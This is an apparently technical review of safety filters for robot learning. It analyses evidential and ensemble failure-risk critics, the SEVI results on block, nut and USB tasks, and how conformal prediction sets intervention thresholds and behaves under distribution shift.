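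$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

If α is 2 and β is 1, the noise variance is 1. The epistemic variance is then 1 when ν is 1, and 0.01 when ν is 100. In the same way, the squared standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of observations, but here the network outputs that number as ν.

Training makes the observed targets likely under the predicted distribution. It also adds a penalty of |target − m| × (2ν + α), so that an error is penalized more heavily when the predicted evidence is high. On nine standard regression datasets, Amini and colleagues found that their method fitted held-out targets at least as well as dropout or an ensemble, within statistical error, and ran about three to four times faster.

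Shithil and Liu apply this to the critic's bootstrapped risk target. They first convert the target to log-odds, because a normal distribution could otherwise extend outside the range from 0 to 1. The uncertainty threshold is therefore also in log-odds, so it corresponds to different ranges of probability at different predicted risks. On their USB task, the filter refuses any action with an epistemic variance of 0.45 or more, a standard deviation of 0.67 in log-odds. Around a predicted risk of 50%, one standard deviation covers 34% to 66%. Around 5%, it covers only about 2.5% to 9%, but the filter refuses that action too.

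### Taking the average or the worst member

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early safety method that uses an ensemble. The agent learns one policy for the task and a reset policy that returns it to its starting position. Before each action, a critic predicts how well the reset policy could bring the agent back. If the predicted value is too low, the reset policy takes over. A mistake can leave the agent somewhere it cannot return from, such as the bottom of a cliff, and then a person has to reset it.

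Eysenbach and colleagues use an ensemble as their critic and tried three rules for combining its members. Under the first, the reset policy takes over only when every member's value is below the threshold; under the second, when the average is; and under the third, when any member's is. On a small grid, the agent explored efficiently only with the first rule, the most permissive, and failed to solve the task with the other two at higher thresholds. On continuous control tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. They suggest that an ensemble helps mostly by making predictions in new states less biased.

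Another test varied the ensemble size from 1 to 50 on a task where a robot pushes a puck. With a single critic, the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets. Adding critics reduced resets slightly. All of these tests were in simulation, and the reported medians include only the training runs that solved the task.

The choice of rule should matter more when the critics make different mistakes. Suppose a filter refuses actions with a predicted risk above 0.2. One action has a true risk of 0.3 and another 0.1. Each critic's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the chances of missing the dangerous action and of a false alarm about the safer one, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.8 between any two critics' errors.

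| Rule | Independent: miss, false alarm | Correlated: miss, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 16%, 16% | 16%, 16% |
| Average of five | 1.3%, 1.3% | 14%, 14% |
| Highest risk of five | 0.01%, 58% | 5%, 30% |

Averaging the critics' predictions greatly reduces both misses and false alarms when their errors are independent, but barely helps when the errors are correlated. In the correlated case, taking the highest prediction still prevents two thirds of the misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Lowering a single critic's threshold would produce a similar tradeoff.

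### When critics agree on the wrong answer

If σ is the standard deviation of each critic's error, ρ the correlation between any two, and M the number of critics, then

$$\text{error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}, \qquad \text{typical spread} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

If five critics have errors with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and correlation ρ = 0.8, their average errs by about 0.092, while their typical spread is about 0.045. With independent errors, the average would err by 0.045 and the spread would be 0.1. A designer who expects the spread to overstate the error, as it does for independent critics, would be badly misled by correlated ones. Adding more critics hardly helps, since the average of 50 would still err by about 0.090, with the same spread.

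The spread is smaller because it reflects only the part of the error that differs between members. Critics trained on the same replay buffer share its gaps. If none of the recorded runs includes a fall from the mossy corner, no member has learned about that danger. Members with the same architecture also tend to fill a gap in similar ways, for instance by predicting the same low risk there as in nearby states.

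Bootstrapping can remove disagreement between critics. In the earlier ledge example, the buffer has no record of the robot driving forward from one step away. Five critics might predict risks of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for that action. The correct value is 0.9, and the wide spread is a useful warning. But if all five train towards a shared target that uses their average of 0.15, each learns a risk of 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 two steps from the edge. They then agree almost perfectly there, although the correct value is 0.81. With separate targets, the five values would range from 0 to 0.36, a spread that would still give some warning.

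Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use a shared target of this kind to train an ensemble of critics for self-driving cars. To keep the critics different, they use random masks that make each one skip some of the recorded transitions. They also add the output of a second network, with fixed random weights, to each critic's own output. Training can compensate for the fixed network where there are data, but elsewhere its output still differs from critic to critic. This makes disagreement a better sign of missing data, though the critics have learned nothing more about the danger.

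An evidential critic has its own version of the problem, because in SEVI the target for one state contains the predicted risk at the next state but not the uncertainty of that prediction. The loss then treats this target as an observation. On the ledge data, thousands of these targets could label driving forward from two steps away as safe, even though they all come from one uncertain prediction about the last step. The critic might therefore assign very low uncertainty to a wrong answer.

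### Two simulated tasks and a USB plug

Shithil and Liu tested their critic on three tasks in which a robot arm works from two camera images and measurements such as the gripper's position. In the first, which is simulated, the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block supported. In the second, also simulated, it carries a square nut to a peg and fits it on. It fails if it drops the nut, moves it out of reach or jams it. In the third, a real Franka arm plugs a USB connector into a computer's motherboard. It must keep out of marked regions and avoid pressing too hard.

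The shifted tests moved the cameras and the stack of blocks, changed the positions of the nut and the peg, and surrounded the USB port with unfamiliar objects and rearranged cables. On the USB task, the distance of the critic's internal features from their usual values averaged about 1.2 in normal runs and exceeded 8.5 in shifted ones. These shifts change what the robot sees and where things are, but not the arm's motors or the weight of the objects. The results therefore provide little evidence about a robot whose brakes become less effective in the rain.

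Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds for risk and uncertainty before the robot began learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts per task. With 50 failures, an estimated detection rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The risk thresholds were 0.44 for the blocks, 0.61 for the nut and 0.65 for the USB plug. When they changed both thresholds by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 9% on every task, but they don't report how this affected unsafe events.

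The recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from a near-failure, with 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. Every filter used the same recovery policy, so differences in results should come from the critic or the rule for intervening.

### Unsafe trajectories caught and missed

The first experiment tested the critics separately from learning. The baselines were a single SQRL-style critic, dropout with ten runs per action, and an ensemble of five. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then the share of unsafe trajectories the critic caught.

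| Test | Single critic | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.85, 77% | 0.82, 74% | 0.90, 86% | 0.93, 92% |
| Blocks, shifted | 0.66, 61% | 0.69, 54% | 0.74, 63% | 0.80, 73% |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52, 23% | 0.59, 31% | 0.64, 39% | 0.75, 66% |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49, 38% | 0.54, 55% | 0.59, 34% | 0.65, 48% |
| USB, familiar | 0.70, 58% | 0.73, 67% | 0.79, 82% | 0.84, 82% |
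| USB, shifted | 0.58, 51% | 0.58, 40% | 0.64, 43% | 0.74, 57% |

SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy in all six tests. But all the critics did worse under shift, and SEVI missed 43% of unsafe trajectories on the shifted USB task. On the shifted nut task, dropout caught more unsafe trajectories than SEVI, but it also raised false alarms on 46% of safe ones, so it was hardly better than guessing.

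Balanced accuracy can hide a loss of safety. On the shifted USB task, the ensemble scored 0.64 and the single critic 0.58, but the ensemble caught only 43% of unsafe trajectories and the single critic 51%. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 would be unsafe:

| Critic | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single critic | 49 | 315 |
| Ensemble | 57 | 135 |
| SEVI | 43 | 81 |

The ensemble has eight more misses than the single critic and 180 fewer false alarms. If a miss is more than 22.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the single critic is better. A lower threshold might let the ensemble catch more failures and still raise fewer false alarms than the single critic. Shithil and Liu describe how they set SEVI's thresholds but not those of the other critics, and they report only one operating point for each critic.

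When the USB task changed from familiar to shifted, the ensemble's alarms fell from 82% to 43% of unsafe trajectories and from 25% to 15% of safe ones. If its members had disagreed about the unfamiliar scenes, and that disagreement had triggered alarms, both rates should have risen. The drop is what one would expect if the members made the same mistakes. SEVI's alarms also fell, from 82% to 57% of unsafe trajectories and from 14% to 9% of safe ones, so its uncertainty check didn't simply reject unfamiliar scenes either.

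SEVI refuses any action that fails either the risk check or the uncertainty check, so adding the uncertainty check can't reduce the number of alarms if the critic and the risk threshold stay the same. Yet the full method raised fewer false alarms than the risk-only version in all six tests. On the shifted USB task, the false-alarm rate was 9% with the uncertainty check and 36% without it. The two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds or in how the critics were trained, but Shithil and Liu don't explain the difference. We therefore can't attribute the improvement in this experiment to the uncertainty check alone.

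### Unsafe events during training

In the second experiment, the filters ran while the robot learned. Each USB method had three training sessions of three hours, and each simulated method had five training runs. SERL is the underlying learning system without a filter. Each cell gives the average number of unsafe events during training and the success rate of the final policy.

| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB |
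|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270, 67% | 450, 52% | 56, 71% |
| Single critic | 220, 75% | 358, 61% | 35, 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 234, 77% | 360, 63% | 32, 66% |
| SEVI | 154, 81% | 310, 67% | 15, 83% |

SEVI reduced unsafe events on the USB task from 35 with the single critic to 15, a drop of 57%. The drop was 30% for the blocks and 13% for the nut. The difference of 20 on the USB task has a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, three sessions per method give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary, and all the sessions used the same recovery policy and thresholds.

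When it checked only risk, SEVI did no better than the single critic in simulation and only slightly better on the USB task. Evidential training therefore didn't noticeably improve the risk estimates in practice, and nearly all the benefit came from the uncertainty check. But the uncertainty check worked poorly by itself. Over the three tasks, the totals were about 479 unsafe events for the combined rule, 626 for the risk-only rule and 695 for an uncertainty-only rule, so the combined rule had 23.5% fewer than risk only and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty only.

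The uncertainty check helped with more than one recovery method. Shithil and Liu repeated the USB comparison with a recovery that backs away after an unwanted contact and with another that frees a stuck arm. The check reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 with the first and from 33 to 15 with the second.

A simpler explanation is that the combined rule hands over to the recovery policy more often, which a risk-only filter with a lower threshold would also do. The gating experiment doesn't compare the two at equal rates of intervention, so it can't show whether using uncertainty improves the timing of interventions. It also leaves out dropout and ensembles, so we don't know whether either would have prevented as many unsafe events. The experiment didn't include the deliberate shifts from the first experiment, and its main source of shift was the robot's changing policy, so we can't infer from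 the reduction from 35 to 15 how the filter would perform among unfamiliar cables.

### What the evidential number measures

The formula that SEVI uses has a known defect. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the targets don't determine all four of the network's outputs. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If α is 2 and this combination equals 2, the following outputs all fit the data equally well:

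| ν | β | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With SEVI's USB threshold of 0.45, the filter would refuse the action in the first two cases and allow it in the third.

The penalty on wrong predictions doesn't determine ν, because it lowers ν whenever any error remains, and faster when the error is larger. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on a curve, tracked how their outputs changed, and found that ν ended up low where the network had made large errors early in training. The "epistemic" uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Networks often learn slowly where data is scarce, which explains why the method tends to work.

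The critic's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be high where outcomes are noisy. The robot slides off the damp patch on one crossing in ten, so individual outcomes keep differing from the prediction however much data the critic has. The penalty then keeps lowering ν, and the estimate may be high even after thousands of crossings. Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this effect on artificial data with more noise on one side than the other, and reduced it by dividing each error by the predicted width of the distribution. SEVI uses the original penalty, so its filter could reject some familiar actions merely because their outcomes vary.

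*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared evidential uncertainty estimates with how much an ordinary network's predictions varied when it was trained on each of 100 fresh training sets from the same source. This variation directly measures how limited data affects a model. The evidential estimates differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data, and their size depended on how strongly the designer had weighted the penalty. Some versions also gave very different values when retrained on identical data.

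SEVI compares the critic's uncertainty with a fixed threshold. Because the uncertainty has no absolute scale, the designer sets the threshold on held-out rollouts, and it may apply only to the critic tested. A designer who retrains the critic should probably set the threshold again.

According to both critiques, the method can still be useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires giving them higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Meinert and colleagues consider such heuristics highly valuable when high uncertainty triggers a fallback, such as handing over to a person. SEVI uses its estimate in a similar way. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to click data, also treats the uncertainty estimate as a useful heuristic and stops training early so that the uncertainty doesn't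 collapse.

Shithil and Liu tested whether uncertainty falls as training data accumulate. They collected 200 runs in which the real arm got stuck between two monitor ports, and trained critics on 10%, 50% and 100% of them, three times each. On 50 other runs from the same place, the critics trained on more data were consistently less uncertain. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes two properties of epistemic uncertainty: it should fall with more data and rise far from the training data. Shithil and Liu's test doesn't cover the second property because every run came from the same spot.

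In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that the uncertainty of evidential classifiers stayed almost constant as data grew, whereas SEVI's fell. They also proved that common training objectives push the network towards a distribution that doesn't depend on the number of examples. Their theorem doesn't cover SEVI's regression loss, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The fall in SEVI's uncertainty also fits Meinert and colleagues' account, since a critic with 20 runs probably makes larger errors than one with 200.

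A related weakness could make false alarms persist. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the training signal shrinks towards zero for examples with very high uncertainty, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the same problem where a model has no evidence. The network then learns least from the examples it is most uncertain about, which for a safety critic could include its few recorded failures. The 2024 paper adds a term to the loss to restore the signal, but SEVI's published loss has no such term.

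On the USB task, SEVI's estimates still did better than the alternatives. Under shift, Shithil and Liu measured a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy) of 0.09 for SEVI, 0.13 for dropout and 0.30 for the ensemble. They also scored how well each method's uncertainty ranked cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SEVI scored 0.94, the ensemble 0.89 and dropout 0.62. The ensemble ranked cases nearly as well as SEVI, and a designer could try to correct its poor calibration with held-out data.

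Independent tests by Meinert and colleagues suggest that simpler estimates can also rank well. They retrained Amini and colleagues' network for judging distances from photographs with an ordinary loss instead of the evidential one, so that it predicted only a mean and a noise level. After longer training, the predicted noise was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A similar baseline on the robot tasks would help show how much SEVI gains from its evidential outputs.

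### Milliseconds and seconds

Speed is one of Shithil and Liu's main arguments for the evidential critic. On the USB robot, evaluating an action took 2.6 milliseconds with SEVI, 2.4 with the single critic, 4.2 with dropout and 8.2 with the ensemble. But this robot chooses an action every 100 milliseconds, so the ensemble uses only 8% of the available time. In the block simulation, which runs at 50 steps per second, the ensemble's 7 milliseconds take up 35% of each step. The ensemble's evaluation time would be a serious obstacle for a faster robot or a much larger network. As a compromise, Shen and colleagues suggest training several models on resampled data and then training one network to reproduce their uncertainty.

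How early a critic flags danger matters more here. Shithil and Liu report when each critic first flagged an unsafe trajectory, as a fraction of the maximum episode length. On the blocks task, SEVI did so after 29% of the six-second maximum and the ensemble after 53%, a difference of about 1.4 seconds. On the USB task, SEVI was about 1.3 seconds earlier. These times count from the start of the episode, so they don't measure how long the robot had left to avoid the failure.

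## Setting the alarm threshold by conformal calibration

Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds from 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task. Conformal prediction uses such held-out runs more formally. It chooses the threshold with a counting rule that limits the error rate on new cases, however inaccurate the critic is, as long as the new cases resemble the held-out ones.

### From held-out failures to a threshold

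Suppose a designer has n unsafe runs that the critic never saw in training. Each run gets a score, which can be any number that is larger when the critic does worse. For a failure-probability critic, a natural score is 1 − r, where r is the highest risk the critic predicted before the fall. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

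$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the filter raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk is 1 − q or more.

With 99 unsafe runs and a miss rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the designer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the threshold is a risk of 0.3. The critic gave a risk below 0.3 to at most nine of the 99 runs.

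The rule works because of exchangeability, the assumption that the held-out runs and the new one could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Independent runs from the same robot in the same surroundings satisfy it. A new unsafe run is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it is among the ten runs the critic rates safest, which happens with 10% probability. This doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy, so even a poor critic meets the target. But a poor critic needs a threshold so strict that the filter also refuses many safe actions, and the guarantee doesn't limit those false alarms.

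A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe runs. With exactly 99, the rule takes the 99th smallest score, which is the largest, so a single run determines the threshold. If someone mislabelled a safe run with a predicted risk of 0.01 as unsafe, the threshold would drop to 0.01. With 50 runs, the rule needs the 51st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only way to meet the target is to refuse everything. In general, n unsafe runs can't support a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), which is a serious limit when failures are scarce. The lowest supported rate is about 2% for 50 runs and 25% for three.

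The example uses one score per run because successive moments of a run depend on each other. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that dividing the allowed error among a run's steps is a simple way to cover the whole run, but can be overly conservative. With 100 steps and a total allowed error of 10%, each step could err only 0.1% of the time, which would require at least 999 held-out runs. Their method instead weights the prediction error at each step and uses the largest weighted error as the run's score.

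A score for the whole run also counts an alarm one step before the fall as a success. If the robot needs five steps to brake, the designer should use only the predictions made at least five steps before the fall.

### What the average hides

The 10% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The true miss rate varies from one set to another, and Tabbara and colleagues give its distribution. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and there is a 6% chance that the true miss rate is above 15%. With 999 runs, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

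The guarantee also averages over states. Suppose 90% of unsafe runs happen at the ledge, where the critic misses 5% of them, and 10% happen in the mossy corner, where it misses 55%. The overall miss rate is the guaranteed 10%, but the critic misses more than half of the unsafe runs in the corner.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in estimating which states a system can reach. Many guarantees limit only the total probability of the states an estimate leaves out, so the estimate can miss a thin, separate region entirely. Finding every part of the reachable set to within a distance r is much harder. Liu et al. prove that, under regularity conditions, the number of independent samples must grow in proportion to 1/r<sup>d</sup> in the worst case, where d is the number of state variables. Halving r therefore takes 64 times as many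 samples with six variables and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

### Calibrating a switch between two controllers

Tabbara and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway with ten state variables. A car must overtake the vehicle in front within 200 steps without hitting it, hitting an oncoming vehicle or leaving the road. The ordinary controller holds a steady course and speed and ignores the other vehicles. A reachability critic V determines when a learned safe policy takes over.

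To calibrate the critic, the researchers simulated 10,000 drives in which the safe policy took over whenever the predicted value of the next state was zero or below. They picked one random state x from each drive. From there, they let the safe policy drive and calculated the value V\*(x) that it achieved. The score is

$$s(x) = \max\{0,\ V(x) - V^{*}(x)\},$$

which measures how much the critic overstated safety. It is zero if the critic was correct or too cautious.

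With α at 6%, the rule takes the 9,401st smallest score as q. The ordinary controller may act only if the next state's predicted value is above q, so calibration raises the switching threshold from 0 to q. The task multiplies distances by 10, so if the critic is accurate, a q of 2.37 keeps the car at least 0.24 units from each edge of a road 2 units wide.

Under the guarantee, the critic overstates the safe policy's value by more than q in at most 6% of all states, not 6% of unsafe states. If the safe policy would fail from only 5% of states, the filter could miss every one of them and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also covers single states rather than whole drives, which have up to 200 states each. V\* is discounted, so it can be positive even if the safe policy later crashes.

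Tabbara and colleagues trained five critics from different random starting weights and calibrated each separately. The ensemble lets the ordinary controller continue if at least one critic's value minus q is above zero. Otherwise, the safe policy of the critic with the largest difference takes over. One version of the ensemble chooses again at every step, and the other keeps its choice until the intervention ends. The table lists the critics in order of q, with α at 6%.

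| Filter | q | Violations in 50 drives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Ensemble, new choice each step | – | 2 |
| Ensemble, choice kept | – | 3 |

All the filters improved on the ordinary controller. The paper describes the ensemble as matching the best critic, although the ensemble had two violations and the best critic had one. Fifty drives are too few to show which is better. The ensemble's practical advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which critic is poor.

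The 6% limit applies to each critic separately, not to the ensemble's choice. Each critic's value minus q may be too high in 6% of states, so at least one of the five could be too high in up to 30%. Because the ensemble chooses the highest value, it favours critics whose values are too high.

### Correcting a safe set

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) use conformal prediction to correct an entire set of supposedly safe states. They train a network to approximate the reachability value on examples from a planner that tries many sequences of control inputs. They then calculate a correction δ and count a state as safe only if its predicted value is above δ.

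They guarantee, with a confidence of at least 1 − 10<sup>−16</sup>, that at most 0.1% of the states in the corrected set are unsafe. If every sampled state is safe, this takes about 36,800 samples, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

The table shows the share of the state space that remained in the corrected set. For the 40-variable system, an abstract test problem, the figures are shares of the correct region instead. DeepReach is an earlier method that trains the network without the planner's examples.

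| System | State variables | DeepReach | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a motor setting | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Abstract system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The vertical drone's true safe set makes up 26.2% of the state space, so the corrected set recovers nearly all of it. DeepReach's two zeros show a general limit of calibration. If unsafe states have some of the highest predicted values, no correction can remove them without also removing the safe ones.

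Feng and colleagues also used the racing car's value function to filter a controller that imitated an expert. Without the filter, the car crashed in all 30 test runs, after 36 metres on average. With it, the car completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without crashing and averaged 187 metres. Thirty runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The 0.1% applies to states drawn at random from the corrected set, but a robot doesn't visit states at random. If its policy enters the unsafe part 50 times as often as random draws would, about 5% of the states it visits are unsafe. The racing car's safe set is also defined only by failures within the next second. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for disturbances or uncertain dynamics, so the guarantee would not cover a wet track.

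### Calibrating on spills

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated a filter on real failures. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. A world model, a network that predicts the results of planned actions, estimates the probability of a spill over the next 16 actions. One version uses only a camera, and the other adds a touch sensor on the gripper, which helps it tell whether the bottle is full.

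The researchers switched the filter off and recorded 50 spills. Each spill's score was 1 minus the peak spill probability predicted during the actions that caused it. With α at 12%, the rule takes the 45th smallest of the 50 scores, which corresponds to the sixth lowest peak probability. The resulting threshold was 0.02 for the camera version and 0.24 for the version with touch.

| Version | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
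|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both versions missed 14% of spills, close to the target, but the camera version refused 82% of harmless pours, compared with 40% for the version with touch. The camera version gave many real spills a low probability, so its threshold had to be very low to catch them.

Kim and colleagues guarantee that the filter accepts at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The guarantee doesn't depend on how often the bottle is full, because the 12% is a share of spills and not of all pours. It would no longer hold if the spills themselves changed, for example with a bottle that pours faster.

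The three guarantees limit different things:

| Method | Error | Limit | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbara and colleagues | The critic overstates the safe policy's value by more than q | 6% | States from drives with the uncalibrated filter |
| Feng and colleagues | A state counted as safe is unsafe | 0.1% | States in the corrected set |
| Kim and colleagues | The filter accepts actions that cause a spill | 12% | Action sequences that cause a spill |

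Only the last is a miss rate in the usual sense. The smaller percentages of the other two don't make them stronger, because their denominators include many safe states.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Suppose a designer calibrated the robot's filter to miss 10% of unsafe runs. The robot then moves to a platform where 20% of unsafe runs are of a new kind that the critic misses half the time, while it still misses 10% of the rest. The miss rate becomes

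$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

The new unsafe runs are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the filter does not signal the change. Eighteen misses in 100 unsafe runs on the new platform would be fairly strong evidence of a problem, but the robot would have fallen in each of those 18 runs.

Rain can be worse if the critic can't observe that the floor is wet. The robot may then fall after approaches that were always safe on a dry floor. The held-out runs contain no such falls, so calibration doesn't lower the threshold enough to catch them.

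### A threshold that changes its own data

The filter itself can also break exchangeability, because a new threshold changes which states the robot visits.

Suppose that, without a filter, the robot has 100 unsafe runs in a month. Ninety are at the ledge, where the critic catches all of them, and ten are in the mossy corner, where it misses all of them, so the miss rate is 10%. With the filter on, the task policy learns to stay away from the ledge, and the unsafe runs there drop to nine. The critic still misses ten runs, but now out of 19, so the miss rate is 53%. The robot falls no more often than the designer expected, even though the miss rate is far above the calibrated 10%. If the designer recalibrates to 10% on the new runs, the threshold has to drop until the filter catches most of the unsafe runs in the corner, and the stricter filter then changes the robot's behaviour again.

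A stricter threshold can also cause failures. Tabbara and colleagues expected violations to decrease as they lowered α, but they didn't consistently. The likely reasons they give are the small number of test drives and the distribution shift caused by the threshold. The safe policy had trained on drives where it took over only when the predicted value reached zero, so it had mostly practised near danger. With a larger q, it takes over while the car is still far from other vehicles and the road's edges. In these unfamiliar states, it can behave unpredictably and cause a violation.

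The results for the five critics fit this explanation, since violations increase in the same order as q. However, q also measures how much a critic overstates what its safe policy can achieve, so critic 2 may instead have had a poor policy. Testing all five at a threshold of zero would help separate the two explanations.

The rice experiment largely avoided this shift because Kim and colleagues ended each trial at the first intervention. Until then, the arm followed its unfiltered policy, as it had when they recorded the calibration spills. A robot that keeps working after an intervention would not have this advantage.

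### Weighting the old cases

If the designer knows how the new cases differ from the old ones, the old ones can still help set the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each held-out case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such a case is in the new surroundings relative to the old, and sets the threshold from the weighted scores.

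Suppose three of 99 held-out unsafe runs happened in the mossy corner, but 20% of unsafe runs on the new platform will happen there. Each corner run gets a weight of 6.6, and each of the others gets about 0.83. The three corner runs then carry a fifth of the total weight, and the 99 runs are only about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. The method also adds the new run's weight and assigns it to an infinitely bad score. If the new run is in the corner, its weight is 6.6 out of a total of 105.6, or 6.25%. Because this exceeds 5%, a target miss rate of 5% would force the filter to refuse everything in the corner.

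The method can estimate the ratios from unlabelled observations on the new platform, without any misses there, as long as the same observation carries the same risk as before. This holds when the robot visits familiar places in different proportions, but not when an unobserved wet floor changes the risk. The held-out runs must also include every kind of case that will occur, because the method can't weight runs from the mossy corner if there are none.

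Changing the threshold often violates this last condition. If the new filter blocks an action that the old one always allowed, it produces runs that could never have appeared in the old data. Even if every run remains possible, the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a ratio of nearly 14,000 for the run, so a few runs could determine the threshold.

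### Adjusting the threshold after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't need to know how the cases have changed. Their method replaces the fixed α in the quantile rule with a working value α<sub>t</sub>, which it updates after each case. Applied to a filter's unsafe cases, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

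where m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the filter missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and η is the step size. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.05, a miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.045 and a catch raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row from a start of 0.1 would push α<sub>t</sub> below zero, and the filter would refuse everything until it had counted eight catches.

In this example, the average miss rate over T unsafe cases stays within (0.9 + η)/(ηT) of the target for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. This margin is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 unsafe cases but 19 points after 100, so the filter could miss up to 29 of the first 100. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares guarantees of this type to a regret bound, which limits the total loss over a series of decisions. Because the guarantee covers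 only the average, the next case could still be much more dangerous.

This method can respond to the new danger only after misses occur. It may suit forecasts of where pedestrians will walk, since a wrong forecast is often harmless and the pedestrian's actual path is observed a moment later. A robot at a ledge would have to fall before each correction. It is also hard to count the unsafe actions the filter catches, because nobody learns whether a blocked action would have been unsafe. If the filter counted only misses, α<sub>t</sub> could only go down, and the filter would eventually refuse everything.

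### Bounds that allow some change

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on the error rate that holds even when exchangeability fails. The designer fixes a weight for each old case in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The error rate is then at most α plus a penalty. The penalty is a weighted average of how much the distribution of the data would change if the new case swapped places with each old one. It is zero if the cases are exchangeable and small if the surroundings change slowly.

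This approach needs no misses, but it does need a limit on how much the cases have changed, and the calibration data can't provide one. In the example with a new kind of unsafe run, suppose the designer knew that the new kind made up 20% of unsafe runs. Even if the critic missed every run of that kind, the overall miss rate would be at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Without knowing that share, the designer can't put a useful limit on the miss rate.

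Favouring recent cases also reduces the amount of usable data. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the new case always has at least 1% of the total weight. A target miss rate below 1% then forces the filter to refuse everything, however many unsafe runs the designer collects.

### Testing the filter that will be used

The most direct response to threshold-induced shift is to collect new data with the calibrated filter switched on. Tabbara and colleagues do this in a second phase, where they fix the switching rule, simulate N new drives from the starting states expected in use, and count the k drives that end in a violation. They model the probability of a safe drive with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (N − k)/(N + 1).

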